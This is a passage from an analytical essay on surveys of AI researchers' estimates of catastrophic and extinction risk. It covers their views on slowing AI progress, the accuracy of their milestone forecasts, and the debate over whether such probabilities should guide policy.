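Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (39%) than slower (35%). At first this seems hard to reconcile with a majority seeing at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress belonged to that majority, around four in ten of its members (about 23% of all respondents) did not want AI to slow down.

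Possibly none of the people who wanted faster progress contradicted themselves. They made up 39% of respondents, and 42% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, so the first group could all belong to the second. They probably don't, but only comparing each person's two answers would show how much the groups overlap. AI Impacts could make that comparison, because nearly everyone who took the survey answered the outcome question, but Grace and colleagues do not appear to report it.

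A 5% risk of extinction does not automatically make slower progress better. Suppose a researcher thinks that a slowdown would delay advanced AI by a year and cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save an expected 40 million lives. If the same researcher expects advanced AI to prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, the delay would also lead to about 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The slowdown comes out ahead on these invented numbers, but small changes to them would reverse the result. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent should lean heavily toward caution, but many people don't count them. And a researcher who thinks a slowdown would not reduce the risk has no reason to want one, however high they think the risk is.

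Respondents to the UCL survey were similarly divided over whether to develop AI as quickly as possible.

By November 2026 opinion may have shifted. Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, and took this as a sign that concern about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. This result and the 35% from three years earlier can't be treated as a trend without knowing who was invited, how many replied and exactly what they were asked, and the organizers' own report is hard to find.

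Sandle's brief description suggests that the questions differed. "Frontier" development means the work of the few companies that build the most capable systems, while AI Impacts asked about progress worldwide. A professor could want OpenAI and Google to slow down and everyone else to speed up. AI Impacts also did not offer stopping as an option. We could not infer from a majority for slowing down what probability of extinction its members had in mind, or whether they were thinking about extinction at all.

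### An important problem for another day

AI Impacts asked three more questions about an argument by Stuart Russell, whose piece on alignment Field later used as a reading. Russell's concern is that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents read a summary, then said how important the problem was and, compared with other problems in AI, how hard it was and how valuable it was to work on today.

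In 2023, 41% of respondents called AI alignment a very important problem, and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. Compared with other problems, 36% considered it harder and 21% much harder. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. The 2022 results were similar. In both years, respondents rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016.

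Without being asked for a percentage, a majority of respondents agreed that the problem at the center of the case for catastrophe is serious, but they didn't rank it ahead of other work. This is probably the most informative result on why stated probabilities and priorities differ.

### What could explain the mismatch

People who give catastrophe a 5% chance may treat it as a low priority because they don't really believe the number they gave, think the danger is far off, or see nothing useful to do about it. The table shows how someone in each position would probably answer four questions.

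| Question | Doesn't mean the number | Thinks the danger is distant | Thinks nothing useful is possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the problem important? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it especially valuable to work on today? | No | No | No |
| Will it be especially valuable to work on in twenty years? | No | Yes | No |
| Would you want to fund a method that was sure to halve the risk? | Not much | Yes, in time | Yes |

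AI Impacts has asked versions of the first two questions. The first identifies people who don't believe the probability they stated, but neither can distinguish people who think the danger is distant from people who think nothing can be done about it. The last two questions could, but no survey of the field seems to have included them.

### Whether researchers mean the number

Fifty-four percent of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important, which suggests that many take the subject seriously when they aren't asked for a percentage. This isn't strong evidence, because calling a problem important doesn't commit them to anything. Field's respondents were also willing to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many of the same people thought the risks were overstated.

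Some answers suggest that respondents didn't mean much by their percentages. In 2023, 55% of those asked blamed concerns about future AI risks mostly on misunderstandings of AI research. Since 57.8% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, at least about 13% must have held both views. Some of them may have been dismissing other people's worries even though their own estimates implied the same worry, but a researcher can consistently believe that the public fears the wrong things and that AI is still dangerous.

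The best test would use data that AI Impacts already has to compare respondents' probabilities of catastrophe with whether they want slower progress. If, say, 60% of those who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance wanted slower progress, compared with 15% of those who gave it 1% or less, the probabilities would be closely tied to something people care about, even if nobody could defend the exact figures. If about 35% of both groups wanted slower progress, we could infer almost nothing from the probabilities about what respondents want. Comparing the probabilities with ratings of concern would be more direct, because a person can think AI dangerous and still see no benefit in slowing it down.

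### Whether the danger seems distant

AI Impacts' question about concern over the next thirty years covered the period up to 2053. The combined forecast in the same survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, so respondents as a group considered it more likely than not to arrive within that period.

However, researchers thought high-level machine intelligence would probably take years to far surpass humans. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Someone who accepted these medians and the 2047 date would have thought vastly superhuman AI more likely than not by 2077, more than fifty years away. They could believe that it might kill everyone and still leave the problem to the next generation of researchers.

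Their expectations for 2043 fit this too. AI Impacts listed eleven traits that people connect with AI risk and asked them how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems would have each one by then. The median answer was at least 50% for ten of the traits. The exception was taking actions to attain power, the trait that matters most in the usual argument that AI could take over.

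The mean probability respondents gave for extinction was 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% within the next hundred years. Different people answered the two versions, but respondents seem to have placed most of the risk within a century. They were not asked about extinction within ten or thirty years, and those answers would be much more useful for explaining what people want to work on now.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, yet the share who wanted more safety research rose by only two points, and they still did not see Russell's problem as especially valuable to work on. If they gave safety work low priority mainly because they thought the technology was far off, their interest should have grown as their forecasts moved closer. This is only weak evidence that timing isn't the whole explanation, since support for safety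 research was already high and people may need more than a year to rethink their priorities.

Researchers who work near the frontier now seem less likely to think they have decades to address the risk. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed called automated AI research an urgent risk, though they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it.

### Whether anything useful seems possible

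The 57% who thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI had a reason to work on something else. A doctoral student with three years of funding would be sensible to choose a moderately important problem they can solve over a very important one they can't. So researchers may avoid the problem because it is hard, even if they don't think the work is hopeless. The 70% who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority probably didn't think it was useless, though they may have expected it to help mainly with smaller risks.

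In its question about the speed of AI progress, AI Impacts told researchers to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Only 35% preferred slower progress. Unless many respondents ignored the instruction, the belief that nobody can slow AI down because any company or country that tried would fall behind can't explain why the other 65% didn't.

*Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees of the leading AI companies, says that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who hold the same view and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. A quiet researcher who agrees might give catastrophe a high probability, carry on with their work as usual, and support a slowdown as soon as somebody arranged one.

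*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, includes a survey designed to find researchers who are worried about AI but aren't acting on it. It would ask under what circumstances they would act and what stops them, rather than asking again whether they are worried. The survey would prepare for a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to make a personal sacrifice to slow work on AI capabilities, but only once the pledge is triggered. Willingness to sign would be better evidence of belief than a percentage given in an anonymous survey. Refusal would be harder to interpret, because a researcher who fears catastrophe might also refuse if they need the income.

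A simpler approach is to ask people how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, did something like this with national security practitioners. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. The result isn't evidence of what AI researchers think, but the same question would be a good one to ask them. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% and would accept 20% has no reason to want AI to slow down. One who puts it at 5%, would accept only 1% and still wants progress to speed up either didn't mean one of those numbers or doesn't believe that slowing down would help.

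## How much their opinion tells us about the risk itself

A survey that reaches a fair sample of machine learning researchers and records honest answers could establish, for example, that a third of them think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing something like human extinction. That finding could be correct whether the real danger is negligible or far above 10%. To estimate the danger from the same answers, we also need researchers to be good at judging it. A perfect poll of astronomers in 1500 would have accurately recorded their nearly unanimous but mistaken belief that the sun went around the earth.

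Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. Those factors include what companies choose to build and what governments allow, which matter a great deal to the risk of extinction. Many researchers also know little about the technical arguments for the risk.

A large sample helps less than one might expect. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when people's errors differ and cancel out. If everyone has read the same headlines, they share part of the error, and averaging can't remove it. When the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

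n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nobody knows how strongly respondents' errors are correlated, but even a modest correlation of 0.2 would make the 2,704 answers to the 2023 outcome question only about as informative as five independent answers.

### How the milestone forecasts have done

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction and learn from it, but AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI could do 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023, the combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

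One of the six was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve one of these problems. In Grace and colleagues' chart ranking the milestones by date, the mathematics problem comes just after high-level machine intelligence, so respondents apparently thought AI would not have an even chance of solving one until after 2047.

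AI reached this milestone, or came very close, within about three years. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and the proof was found with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who use the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

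Both are Millennium Prize problems, though it is debatable whether either proof meets the condition about human input. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Live Science reports a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes solution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if neither proof strictly counts, AI came much closer to the milestone by 2026 than a date after 2047 would suggest.

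It would be unfair to judge the other 38 forecasts by this one striking item. The timing also makes the comparison unfair, because a forecast that was too late is proven wrong as soon as AI does the task, while one that was too early can't be proven wrong until its date has passed. Many of the dates forecast in 2023 fall between now and 2033, so most of the errors visible by late 2026 will be forecasts that were too late. Some milestones also haven't been reached and weren't expected to be. For example, respondents did not expect a robot to be able to wire a new house within ten years, and none appears to have done so.

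The 2016 forecasts have had longer to prove right or wrong. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 of them and estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the milestones to have happened by then, and ten had. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and playing games.

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for the experts' forecasts. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Shuffling the experts' dates among the milestones gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

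The experts' score is less impressive compared with that of another simple rule. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. The experts originally did slightly better, but after a later correction to two of Levermore's judgments, their score was also 0.21, though Levermore's method slightly worsens their score by rounding their probabilities down.

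Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also predicted later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys. They did the same for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople.

Other experts have made similar errors. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) predicted AI's scores on several tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened:

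| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

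Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by a wider margin. But both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a formula that extended the current trend.

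### What a wrong date implies about danger

Researchers who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its danger, because their answers to the outcome question didn't depend on when they thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

Answers to the century version of the extinction question depend only weakly on when researchers expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive. Suppose a researcher in 2023 saw an 80% chance that it would arrive within a hundred years and, if it did, a 6% chance that it would cause extinction in that period, for an overall probability of 4.8%. If the researcher now considers its arrival within the century certain, the answer rises only to 6%.

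The error matters more if rapid AI progress is itself dangerous. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Panelists explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

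Researchers who share this view should have become more worried as AI progressed faster than they had forecast. It isn't clear that many share it, since the median estimate for the worst outcome stayed the same in 2023, when forecasts moved to earlier dates.

A poor forecasting record could also be a reason to trust researchers' estimates of danger less, though it wouldn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The tournament offers some evidence on this, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk.

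So the wrong forecasts about mathematics are mainly a reason for wider uncertainty. But quiet researchers who dismissed catastrophe in 2023 because they expected machines to be incapable of original reasoning for decades have lost that reason, though they may have others.

Some of the 2023 forecasts bear more directly on danger than those about mathematics do. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices, and 61% of respondents said it was unlikely or very unlikely. If they are wrong, they will have underestimated progress that should make AI safer.

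### Where researchers stand among other groups

The table compares the median answers of several groups. The century version of the AI Impacts question best matches the other groups' questions, most of which cover the period up to 2100.

| Group | Date | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
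| Nuclear and biological risk experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| General existential risk experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute expert panel | 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
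| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Machine learning researchers, most of them quiet, give estimates close to those of the tournament's AI experts. The gap between 3% and 5% could easily come from the broader AI Impacts question or from chance, since the margin of error on the 3% runs from about 0.5% to 10%. The 2026 panel isn't directly comparable, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could fall far short of extinction, and a permanent loss of control might kill nobody.

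The safety leaders gave much higher estimates. They answered in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Those answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the lowest matched the median AI Impacts answer. Some of the gap exists because their question also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One person put extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment, which might not be bad.

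Most of the gap probably comes from who was asked. People go into AI safety because they think the risk is high, so we would expect a high median from them whatever the true risk is. Selection affects the other groups too. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they may also find it easier to imagine disaster.

Superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the other tournament group and were no more accurate overall, so the fact that they did not choose their careers because of AI is not enough reason to consider them the best judges. We can't tell from the comparison which group is right, but quiet researchers are far less worried than the people who lead the field's safety work, and their median risk estimate was more than ten times that of the superforecasters.

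### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose phrase "normal technology" the UCL team borrowed, think policymakers should ignore surveys like these. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government can't restrict people's freedom based on a probability unless it can explain where the number came from. They reject three possible sources for a probability of AI extinction.

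One is past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no similar set of cases exists for superintelligent machines. Data on smaller harms are not a substitute. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk, but that estimate would cover only today's technology.

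Another source is theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid wiping out a civilization, even though nobody has seen it happen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. No comparable theory covers how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good forecasting record is no reason to trust someone's estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

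The error would hardly affect the forecaster's score. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below the 1% floor, and the two forecasts for it differ by less than a percentage point. With a floor of ε, the average gap between their scores on a standard logarithmic rule is around ε², and distinguishing that gap from luck takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts. The tournament has resolved 38 questions, far fewer than the hundred million forecasts needed for a 1% floor or the 160,000 needed for a 5% floor, which is closer to what critics suspect of survey respondents.

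Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement either. Tournament participants spent months trying to persuade one another and had money at stake, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ran from 0.25% to 12%.

This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement, but a weaker one about whom to believe instead. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust any of the estimates, we should trust the forecasting experts' over the AI experts'. However, they wrote in 2024, before the tournament results showed that the two groups were equally accurate.

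A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because we can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones, which they think are worth forecasting. But we have so far learned nothing about extinction from how accurately people forecast milestones.

### Grace's reply

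Grace argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology carefully or rush it has to guess at the benefits and harms. Good models would be better, but where none exist, Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice supports the point about guessing. They recommend policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgment about a danger they consider impossible to quantify. A reader who commented on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

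Grace's argument doesn't show that machine learning researchers are the right people to ask. They know more than most people about what AI can do and how quickly it has changed, but not about how governments would handle a crisis. A decision-maker who has to guess might do better to consult several kinds of expert and read their reasons, which a survey of probabilities doesn't provide.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Grace says it is often better to respond to the forecasts with more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to using the estimates only as a signal that some experts think the risk is significant. Neither side would want a law that treats 5% as a known probability. Funding research into the risk requires much less evidence, because it is enough that nobody has shown the risk to be negligible.

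A single probability can't show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on how many of the three unseen sides have stars.

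Lohn suggests asking experts to divide 100% among their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. One quiet researcher might be 5% certain that it will and 95% certain that it won't, which nearly rules catastrophe out. Another might have hardly any view, being 0.1% certain that it will, 1.9% certain that it won't, and 98% ignorant. Both would write 5% in an AI Impacts survey, because the ratio between their two certainties is the same.
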